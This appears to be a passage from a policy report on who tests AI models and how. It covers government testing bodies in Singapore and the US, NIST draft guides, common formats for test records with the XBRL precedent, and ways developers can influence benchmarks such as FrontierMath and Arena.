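In Singapore, a government agency is in charge and companies have a supporting role. The Infocomm Media Development Authority built AI Verify, which combines technical tests of an AI system with questions about how its owner manages it. In 2023 the agency released the code and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that it owns. The foundation's premier members help set its direction, and the first included Google, IBM and Microsoft. The foundation's Project Moonshot, released in 2024, tests language models with benchmarks and with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The International Network for Advanced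 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names both Moonshot and Inspect as tools that come with many benchmarks installed.

A company can influence a test it doesn't own by helping to choose what the test covers. The Singaporean foundation and MLCommons are alike in this respect, although they have different owners.

### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department created the US government's AI testing centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The Commerce Department kept the centre within NIST.

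Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People can follow such changes, but a program that sorts audit records by the tester's name would count three organisations.

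NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. The centre helps companies develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary testing agreements with them and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

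The centre also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty gives it a reason not to publish a finding that an American model is dangerous, even if no company asks it to withhold the finding, because publication might encourage another country to regulate the model. The agreements are voluntary, so a company unhappy with one test could also refuse the next.

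The centre is small for its duties. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. At Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, the whole budget would pay for at most ten moderate-assurance audits.

Its leadership has been unstable too. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press reports that the successor resigned, but Representative Ro Khanna (2026), in a letter to the Commerce Department, cites public reporting that the White House ousted both men.

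### The draft guides

The centre's main contribution to common testing methods is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is mainly for technical staff and has three stages:

1. Define the objective of the test and select benchmarks.
2. Implement the test and run it.
3. Analyse the results and report them.

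NIST didn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders have to rely on critics who published their own. Princeton University's comment concerned agents that fail when someone rewords a request. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, and 17 other organisations made a different criticism. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how NFHA applied the draft to one of its own tests. NFHA had several language models recommend homes to buyers and checked whether the models steered people towards different areas because of race.

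NFHA concluded that the most important decisions came in the first stage, when testers choose what to measure. A team can follow every technical recommendation and still miss discrimination if it didn't plan to measure it. Automated scoring missed invented answers and faulty prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw data. NFHA also identified a maintenance problem. A test stops working if a company withdraws the model that the test uses as its judge.

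The 18 organisations asked NIST to require discrimination checks in areas such as housing, lending and employment, help create benchmarks for those areas, and require monitoring once a system is in use. NIST can't require much in a voluntary guide, and some of these requests go beyond automated benchmarks, but the central criticism is sound. NIST could address much of it by asking testers to list the groups and harms they did not examine, which would take a few lines in a report.

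NIST's list of AI news, which runs to late November 2026, includes no final version of the guide. Testers can use the draft in the meantime, but their reports should cite the January draft rather than just "NIST AI 800-2", because the final recommendations may differ.

On 24 November the centre published a draft on another kind of test, with comments due by 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces it as NIST SP 2400-801. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use an AI system instead of, say, an internet search. In a simple study, researchers divide volunteers into two groups at random and give only one group the AI system. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it, then:

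uplift = p₁ − p₀

The standard error is calculated as in an unpaired comparison of two models. Suppose 27 of 60 people succeed with the AI system and 18 of 60 succeed without it. The uplift is 15 percentage points and its standard error is 8.7 points, a ratio of only about 1.7, so the uplift could be due to chance. At the same success rates, the study would need 79 people in each group for the ratio to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96. Recruiting volunteers costs far more than sending a model another hundred questions, so agreement on methods is especially valuable here. The record formats will also need work, because Every Eval Ever has categories for single questions, conversations and agents, but none for experiments on people.

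### The pause in public reports

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order. Officials were worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction. The Journal's sources expected the centre to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

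Two weeks later, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

Some publication continued. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, with error bars and appendices on its methods. Later items in NIST's news list cover the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and advice on responding to incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But Khanna complained in August that the centre was refusing to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI, so even work on foreign models was not always public.

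The published items were mostly general guidance and assessments of Chinese models. A selection like this can mislead readers even if every report is accurate, because someone who reads about security flaws in a Chinese model can't tell whether the centre found similar flaws in an American one and kept them private.

### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order that led to the pause, dated 2 June 2026, calls for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

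According to Budd's letter, the order requires the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

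The White House finalized the AI testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. By then, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports the group's concern that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then refused to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal leaves outsiders with no good way to test the allegation, though it doesn't show that the allegation is true.

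The government has good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because they could help attackers. It could still make public who tests a model, how long the test lasts and how a company can challenge the result, since none of this would reveal the questions. Another part of NIST already runs a blind-data program that keeps the test items secret but makes the scoring formula public.

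### The international network

Government institutes founded the international network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its current name lists measurement first and no longer includes the word "safety". Members learn the most about how testers differ when they run the same test together.

In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran their first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts about a supplied text, and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. In 2025 a larger group tested models in ten languages and compared an AI judge's grades with human reviewers' grades. The two differed often enough that the group recommended continued human checks. Another exercise that year tested agents for leaks of sensitive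 information, fraud and hacking, but focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best.

These exercises are good at exposing choices that testers forget to write down. They provide little evidence of how often testers disagree in ordinary work, because there have been only a few exercises and the participants planned the tests together.

The network's July 2026 guide to automated evaluation is for independent testers, especially new ones. It builds on the draft of NIST AI 800-2 and adds advice on getting a model's best performance. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever software can score easily, even if they meant to measure something else. Testers should therefore compare automatic grades with human grades on a representative sample. The guide leaves open whether using a version of a test that needs less computing power counts as good practice.

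The guide excludes a great deal:

- building new tests
- interpreting results
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them
- assessments that need specialists in a field
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of uplift in people
- open-world evaluations, a new field that studies AI systems in less controlled settings

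The guide is short, and the network may cover some of the missing areas later. For now, a tester could follow all its advice and still have no shared method for deciding whether an agent is safe to release. The lack of guidance on interpreting results matters most for audits, because an auditor has to explain what a score means for a particular claim.

The members also depend on one another's work. The guide refers readers to the American draft for more detail on several points, including how to choose benchmarks, so the network would have to revise the guide if NIST dropped or rewrote the draft.

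### Political control

Public maintenance has worked best for things that a government can release once and others can then copy. Inspect is the clearest success. Companies and several governments use it, and ministers cannot withdraw the versions these users already have. The published guides are similarly hard to withdraw. Public maintenance has been weaker for activities that need repeated permission, such as testing unreleased models and publishing the results.

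In the US, that permission has moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, the White House had asked officials at the centre to report to it informally.

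Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and they may be right. A larger budget would help the government understand the models, but it would help outsiders check the findings only if the centre could also publish them.

Political control is a separate danger from control by the tested companies. OpenAI called for a stronger centre a week before news of the pause in public reports. Even if the centre had refused all help from developers, Cairncross could still have told it to stop publishing. The two dangers can also combine. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry, and a government that favours the industry could cause this without any company asking.

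The British institute had a budget about eight times that of the American centre and was independent of the US government, but this did not fully protect it either. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. A US official explained that the developers were "American companies" and that the US wanted to secure its own systems first. The institute had no legal right to demand access, because developers provide it voluntarily. It still had Inspect and its staff, but it could not test the model it wanted to. It later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

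## Getting developers and auditors to use a common format

Developers choose how to report their own tests, and they sometimes benefit when nobody can compare the results. Suppose Example Lab's model scores 82% on a benchmark and a rival's model scores 85%. If the companies used different harnesses, Example Lab can truthfully tell customers that the scores aren't comparable. With complete records of both runs, Example Lab could no longer make that claim, and the records might also show that its model needed three times as many attempts as the rival's.

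Companies have even less reason to publish bad news. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Twelve published results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a product, while risk results could help someone sue the company that published them.

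Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from model developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, asking about tests for problems such as bias and energy use. One said that tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The researchers also rated published reports for detail on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party sources 2.64. Part of that gap arises because the researchers searched for third-party papers on these topics but included developers' reports even if they didn't cover them.

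Economists have a reason to expect developers to disclose their results anyway. If three developers' models would score 80, 70 and 60 on a comparable test and none of them publishes, buyers assume the average, 70, for each. The first developer can raise buyers' estimate of its model to 80 by publishing, which lowers their estimate for the other two to 65. The second can then raise its own estimate to 70 by publishing, and buyers can infer that the third model would score 60.

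This chain breaks if publishing a proper record costs too much, or if buyers don't notice which developers haven't published. If publishing costs as much as 6 points of reputation are worth, the first developer still publishes but the second doesn't. If it costs the equivalent of 4 points, the second publishes too. Converters help lower the cost, and public tables with visible gaps help buyers notice missing records.

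### Customers and insurers

Business customers may already be pushing developers towards openness. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They averaged 78 points out of 100, compared with an average of about 41 across all 13 companies. This is only a correlation, and one company declined to take part because it considered such transparency inappropriate for firms that serve businesses. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one.

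A large buyer, such as a public hospital, could contractually require a test record in a named format, and an insurer could charge more to cover a system without one. Both would have to list the fields they want, because a developer could satisfy a contract that asks only for "evaluation results" by sending a PDF.

Auditors also need a reason to adopt a common format. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes accrediting AI auditors against minimum standards. An accrediting body could make a common record format one of those standards, so that every accredited auditor would have to use it.

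### Scores on a model's own page

Hugging Face offers developers and testers a different reward: visibility. Its website hosts AI models and datasets, and many people choose a model there. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced a feature that puts test scores on a model's page. It works like this:

1. The owner of a benchmark adds a file that describes how to run the test, in a format based on Inspect's.
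2. Anyone who has tested a model proposes a small results file for that model's page.
3. The score appears on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard, with a badge that shows where it came from.

A results file for Tern 2 might look like this:

```yaml
- dataset:
    id: example-lab/science-questions
    task_id: hard
  value: 41.2
  notes: "no tools"
  source:
    name: EvalEval
    url: <address of the full record>
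```

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only the dataset, task and value as required. The most useful part is an optional link, which can lead to a full Every Eval Ever record. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that adds this link automatically. The converter also checks for scores already on the page, flags conflicts and waits for the contributor's approval before proposing anything.

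This is a good division of labour because the short file takes a minute to write and readers who need more can follow the link. But the short file can mislead people who read only that file, because it has no field for a score's scale. Hugging Face's own examples give one score as 20.90 and another as 0.412.

The word "verified" can also mislead readers, because its meaning varies. On Hugging Face, it means that the test ran on the company's computing service with Inspect. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, it means that the results came from an organisation's official account. Example Lab could therefore earn the coalition's checkmark for a false score by submitting it from its own official account.

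A model's owner can also close a proposal or hide a result on the model's page. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, so a careful reader can find out that a score was there, but most readers won't check the history.

The largest gap is for models without a page. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models are available only as hosted services, so there is nowhere to put the file, and the coalition's converter lists such models as missing. Community Evals is therefore most useful for open-weight models, whose results outsiders could already check most easily. According to its guide, the converter covers only four benchmarks. One of them is GSM8K, on which Hugging Face had already reported scores above 94% when it launched the feature.

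### What leading developers publish

Neither the transparency index nor the Every Eval Ever database identifies a leading developer that routinely publishes complete, machine-readable records of its flagship models' tests. IBM and AI21 Labs come closest. They are the only two of the 13 companies to release the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability tests, and only IBM did so for a risk test. Code and prompts let an outsider rerun a test, but they don't record what happened when the company ran it. None of the 13 disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

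Meta has shown that a large developer can do more. In 2024 it released the prompts and the model's answers for many of its Llama 3.1 tests, in its own format. A year later, Llama 4 didn't meet the index's standard for reproducible capability tests.

The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline because 55 of the 100 criteria were new and some of the others had become stricter. Participation is clearer evidence of a decline, since fourteen companies submitted their own reports in 2024 and only seven did in 2025, even though Wan and colleagues contacted more companies that year. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, so later releases may score differently.

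*Evaluation Cards* argues that developers have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, because the forms repeat work already done for model cards. Voluntary adoption is most likely where an evaluation harness automatically produces results in the shared format, because nobody then has to decide to be transparent after seeing a bad score.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws require developers to document or disclose tests, but none of them names a format that software can read.

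| Rule | In force | What developers must provide | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | enforceable for new models since 2 August 2026 | documentation of tests and results, for authorities on request | none |
| EU code of practice | for companies that sign it | a documentation form, plus a safety report for the riskiest models | a form for people, not a data schema |
| California's SB 53 | since January 2026 | a public summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | none; a model card is enough |
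| New York's RAISE Act | from January 2027 | a published safety plan and reports of serious incidents | none |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a standard. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must use standardised test protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't name any, and a developer could reasonably argue that few exist.

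The code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits them to keeping their documentation up to date. The form for this is a PDF, according to the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm Sidley. A regulator who wanted to compare 30 models would have to copy the answers out of 30 documents.

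The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies to send the EU's AI Office all relevant test results and explain how they ran and scored each test. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the office asks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

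Five samples help a reader understand a test but can't confirm its score. If 5% of the grades are wrong, the chance that five random samples include at least one wrong grade is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The office would do better to routinely ask for the whole item-level file, which it could do without making the file public.

*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that enforcement of the EU AI Act starts a year later for models already on the market in August 2025 than for those released afterwards. For the newer models, the European Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission issue detailed rules on measurement methods to make documentation comparable. This is probably the most direct legal way to establish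 a common format in Europe, although the Act specifically mentions computing power and energy use, not test scores.

The American laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but a company can write it in any style and may black out trade secrets. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, went further by requiring developers to keep enough detail for someone else to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

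### Formal standards

Laws often leave technical details to standards bodies. In 2024, Howell and Ifayemi compared eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI. They found that the frameworks stressed documentation but gave little detail about its form or content. They recommended that standards bodies make a common form a priority.

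Existing standards mostly cover things other than a common format for results. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can get certified under it without publishing any scores. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing, and its 2025 overview applies general software-testing standards to AI. Those standards include templates for test documents, which could help an auditor write a plan but wouldn't make two benchmark scores comparable.

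The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. Even if they had met the deadline, developers of general-purpose models would still have lacked a format for their test results.

### Company accounts as a precedent

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let companies try a reporting format called XBRL voluntarily, under its *XBRL Voluntary Financial Reporting Program on the EDGAR System* (2005), before requiring it. XBRL labels each number in a company's accounts with tags that software can read, such as "net profit", in dollars, for the second quarter of 2008. Accounting researchers examined voluntary annual reports from 2006 and 2008 and found significant errors in almost all of them.

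The SEC then required tagging in stages. Compliance Week reported that companies with more than $5 billion of publicly held shares, roughly the 500 largest, had to start in June 2009. Smaller companies followed over the next two years. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* explains that the delay gave software firms time to build tools and let small companies learn from large ones.

XBRL US (2009), an industry consortium, released the vocabulary for the first filings. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules, later took it over and updates it every year. The law requires companies to use the vocabulary, but legislators don't have to vote on each new tag because the board makes the updates.

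Errors were common at first. The magazine CFO reported that an automatic check had found 18,695 mistakes among 1.6 million tagged facts in about 3,400 filings, which is just over 1% of the facts but 5.5 mistakes per filing. Compliance Week reported that a different measure of errors fell from 71% in the first wave of filings to 10% in the second. An XBRL US official attributed the drop to the SEC's filing system, which had begun to reject files that broke its rules. This is encouraging for AI records because a validator costs little, although it can't catch a false number in the correct format.

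Custom tags proved harder to fix. According to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting*, companies could choose from about 13,000 standard tags and create their own where none fitted. *Flex or Break?* found that 40% of the custom tags it examined from April 2009 to June 2010 were unnecessary, because a standard tag already had the same meaning. SEC staff were still tracking the problem in SEC's *U.S. GAAP*, which covers 2022 to 2024. Every Eval Ever's free-form `additional_details` section could lead to the same problem, so its maintainers should regularly check its contents and turn frequent entries into standard fields.

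People disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. Treasury & Risk's *The XBRL Clock Starts Ticking Now* (2008) quotes an auditors' representative who wanted the SEC to examine that question during the phase-in. The same article repeats a claim that most smaller companies in Japan had saved 20% of their labour in the first year. A later survey by the US accountants' professional body put the average cost for small companies at about $5,500 a year, roughly 45% less than in 2014. *The Cost of Structured Data* (2017), published by the investors' organisation CFA Institute, looked for ways to reduce the cost so that everyone could use the data.

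Some of the people XBRL was meant for did not use it. Columbia Business School warned in *SEC-mandated XBRL data at risk of being irrelevant to investors and analysts* (2013) that few investors would use the data without better reliability and better tools. Cooley's *XBRL* quotes researchers who couldn't find a single current or potential user who was comfortable with the data's reliability. These judgements date from the system's first years. In 2018 the SEC began moving companies to a version that puts the tags inside the readable report, so that they no longer had to file two versions of the same accounts. AI developers could similarly embed test records in their model cards.

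### Whether to require a format now

Accountants had spent decades agreeing on what "net profit" means before anyone had to tag it in XBRL. AI testers have no such agreement on what counts as one attempt by an agent, so a compulsory "success rate" field could put the same label on very different measurements. Readers might then trust the comparison more than they do now, when the differences are visible.

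The law could also lock in immature methods. A rule written in 2023 would probably have required developers to report the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt, which suited the multiple-choice tests of the time. It would not have covered an agent's scaffold, time limit or network access. The SEC took four years to move from a voluntary program to a compulsory one, and AI benchmarks can become too easy much faster than that. If the law named particular benchmarks, companies would have to keep running them long after they had stopped distinguishing between models.

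A common format would add proportionally more work for small testers. If a compliant record takes 20 hours, it adds 1% to a 2,000-hour audit but 50% to a 40-hour test by a university group. Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting requirements could burden small developers and organisations in poorer countries, and that public criticism of gaps could encourage superficial compliance. Disclosure rules can also achieve little. Under New York City's hiring law, outsiders could not tell exempt employers from those that ignored the law. Companies may also work on what the form covers and neglect the rest. Howell and Ifayemi fear that countries could agree only on the least demanding requirements.

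The most serious danger is that companies will test less. If every test creates a public record that rivals and lawyers can compare, companies can most easily avoid a bad result by skipping the test.

Careful design can address much of this. Batzner and colleagues number the versions of their schema. A law could therefore require "the current version" of such a format and leave updates to a maintainer, much as US accounting rules do. This works only if the maintainer has secure funding and decides quickly.

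A small set of required fields would limit both the cost and the number of definitions made too early. It could contain the model version, the tester, the date, the versions of the benchmark and harness, any scaffold, the prompts, the number of items, the score with its unit, and a link to the item-level file. For each missing entry, the tester would choose between "unknown", "not applicable" and "withheld", so readers could tell whether information was left out deliberately or by oversight. Companies may still leave out important settings, as Batzner and colleagues acknowledge.

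The law can also let developers use any benchmark but require whoever publishes a score to publish the record behind it. This should work well for capability scores, because companies want to advertise them and would lose sales by staying silent. It would work badly for risks, because companies often benefit from staying silent about them. For those, the law has to require an assessment and a report of its result, as SB 53 already does in summary form.

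On balance, a narrow requirement for the largest developers to use the common format seems justified now. They already have the data, and the core fields record facts about a test run that they can report before the science of testing matures. Smaller testers could join once free converters produce the records for them. It is too early to require a common format for audit findings, because auditors have not agreed on criteria for a field such as "safe to release".

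## How developers can influence the measurements

Whoever decides which tests count and what a record must contain can change how every company's results look. AI developers have a large stake in those decisions and know their own systems better than anyone. Capture occurs when companies control or steer the standard or public body meant to measure them. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an engineer may honestly believe that a test is unfair to their employer's model and be wrong in a way that helps the employer.

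A standard written without developers may be unusable, so excluding them would not solve the problem. In the Gemini pilot, only Google's engineers knew how much code they would have to rewrite to meet the planned safeguard.

A developer can usually contribute expertise to a benchmark without capturing it if outsiders can check the contribution and someone else decides what to do with it. For example, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini found grading errors in CORE-Bench that had lowered an Anthropic model's score, but the leaderboard team decided whether to correct them. If Anthropic had regraded the tasks privately and published only the higher score, outsiders could not have told whether it had corrected errors or cheated.

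### Paying for a test

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only after OpenAI's announcement that the company had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch AI's paper did not acknowledge this support. The Decoder repeated the post's claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about the funding.

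Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see all the problems, and the solutions to all but 50 of them.
- Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

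Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director at Epoch AI, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. That explains why Epoch AI did not tell the public, but it later acknowledged that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

Epoch AI confirms the funding, the ownership and the late disclosure, but there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The 50 problems with withheld solutions could help test whether it did, but Epoch AI was still finalising them when it published its clarification, after o3's score had appeared.

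Fifty problems are also too few to detect a modest advantage. Suppose a model solves about 25% of both the 50 protected problems and the other 250. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is:

√(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) ≈ 0.067

The gap between a model's scores on the protected problems and on the others has to reach about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. A model that solved 25% of the protected problems and 37% of the others would pass the check. OpenAI also receives the text of the protected problems, so it could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them.

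Even without training on the questions, a sponsor can use them to choose between versions of a model or improve its prompts, while its rivals can't see them. The sponsor also influences which abilities get a good test. Epoch AI says in its defence that such a test costs a lot to build and that it approached several other funders first. That is a serious point, because FrontierMath might otherwise have been much smaller or not have existed. OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems, and Epoch AI has promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start.

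### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names, then published only the score of the version they released. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10 from January to March 2025. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

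Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of N scores exceeds their average by about c × s, where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The two sides disagree strongly about s. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which imply an s of roughly 65 and 27 respectively. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would imply an s of about 5.

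Part of s is luck in the voting, which new votes gradually correct after release. The rest comes from real differences between the versions and remains. LMArena considers this second part legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that wins the most votes isn't necessarily the best at anything else, and a developer that submits only one version has no others to choose from.

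Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so LMArena is right, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error and probably reflects a real difference.

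Developers also get data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test whether this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena's questions. The experiment shows that the data can improve results on similar tests, but it doesn't measure how many points any developer gained on Arena.

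One of the disputes is mostly about definitions. LMArena rejects the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data and puts the share at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. When open-weight models are included, Singh and colleagues' total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

LMArena also denies giving anyone special treatment. It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, lets any developer submit versions when LMArena has capacity, and tested nine versions for Cohere in early 2025. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this interest. LMArena's operators confirm that the private testing took place, but it is uncertain how many points it added to developers' scores and whether small developers knew they could do the same.

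Meta's Llama 4 provides clearer evidence of a misleading score. The leaderboard ranked a special version that Meta had tuned to please human voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" and that the company's reading of the policy did not match what Arena expected. Willison also criticised Arena's first reply to the study. Arena stressed that it publishes only the released model's score, but this rule keeps the other scores hidden.

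Arena has fixed some of this. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena removes a model tested before release if the public version is different, and marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't define "enough". An earlier version required 2,000 new votes if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its score stabilises. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of perhaps three versions at a time and for permanent publication of every score.

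Arena now sells detailed evaluations to companies on its leaderboard and to other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million from this service. A stricter rule on private testing could therefore cost Arena money, though this doesn't show that it has favoured a customer.

### Seats on committees

Companies can also help write the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half the members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Membership takes a lot of time and is usually unpaid, so a large company can send several people more easily than a charity can send one.

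Companies can reasonably answer that a technical standard needs people who build the technology. The headcount is also weak evidence of capture, because companies compete with one another and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. A history of the drafts would be better evidence if it showed who proposed each change, and whether changes that weakened a requirement came mostly from companies that would have to meet it.

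Such a change to a test record could be tiny. Suppose a committee plans to require the cost and the number of attempts for every agent. A company whose agent needs many attempts proposes making both fields optional, because small testers may not have the figures. The reason is sound, but the change would also let the company leave out the figures that show its agent's weakness.

### Access and the dispute at OpenAI

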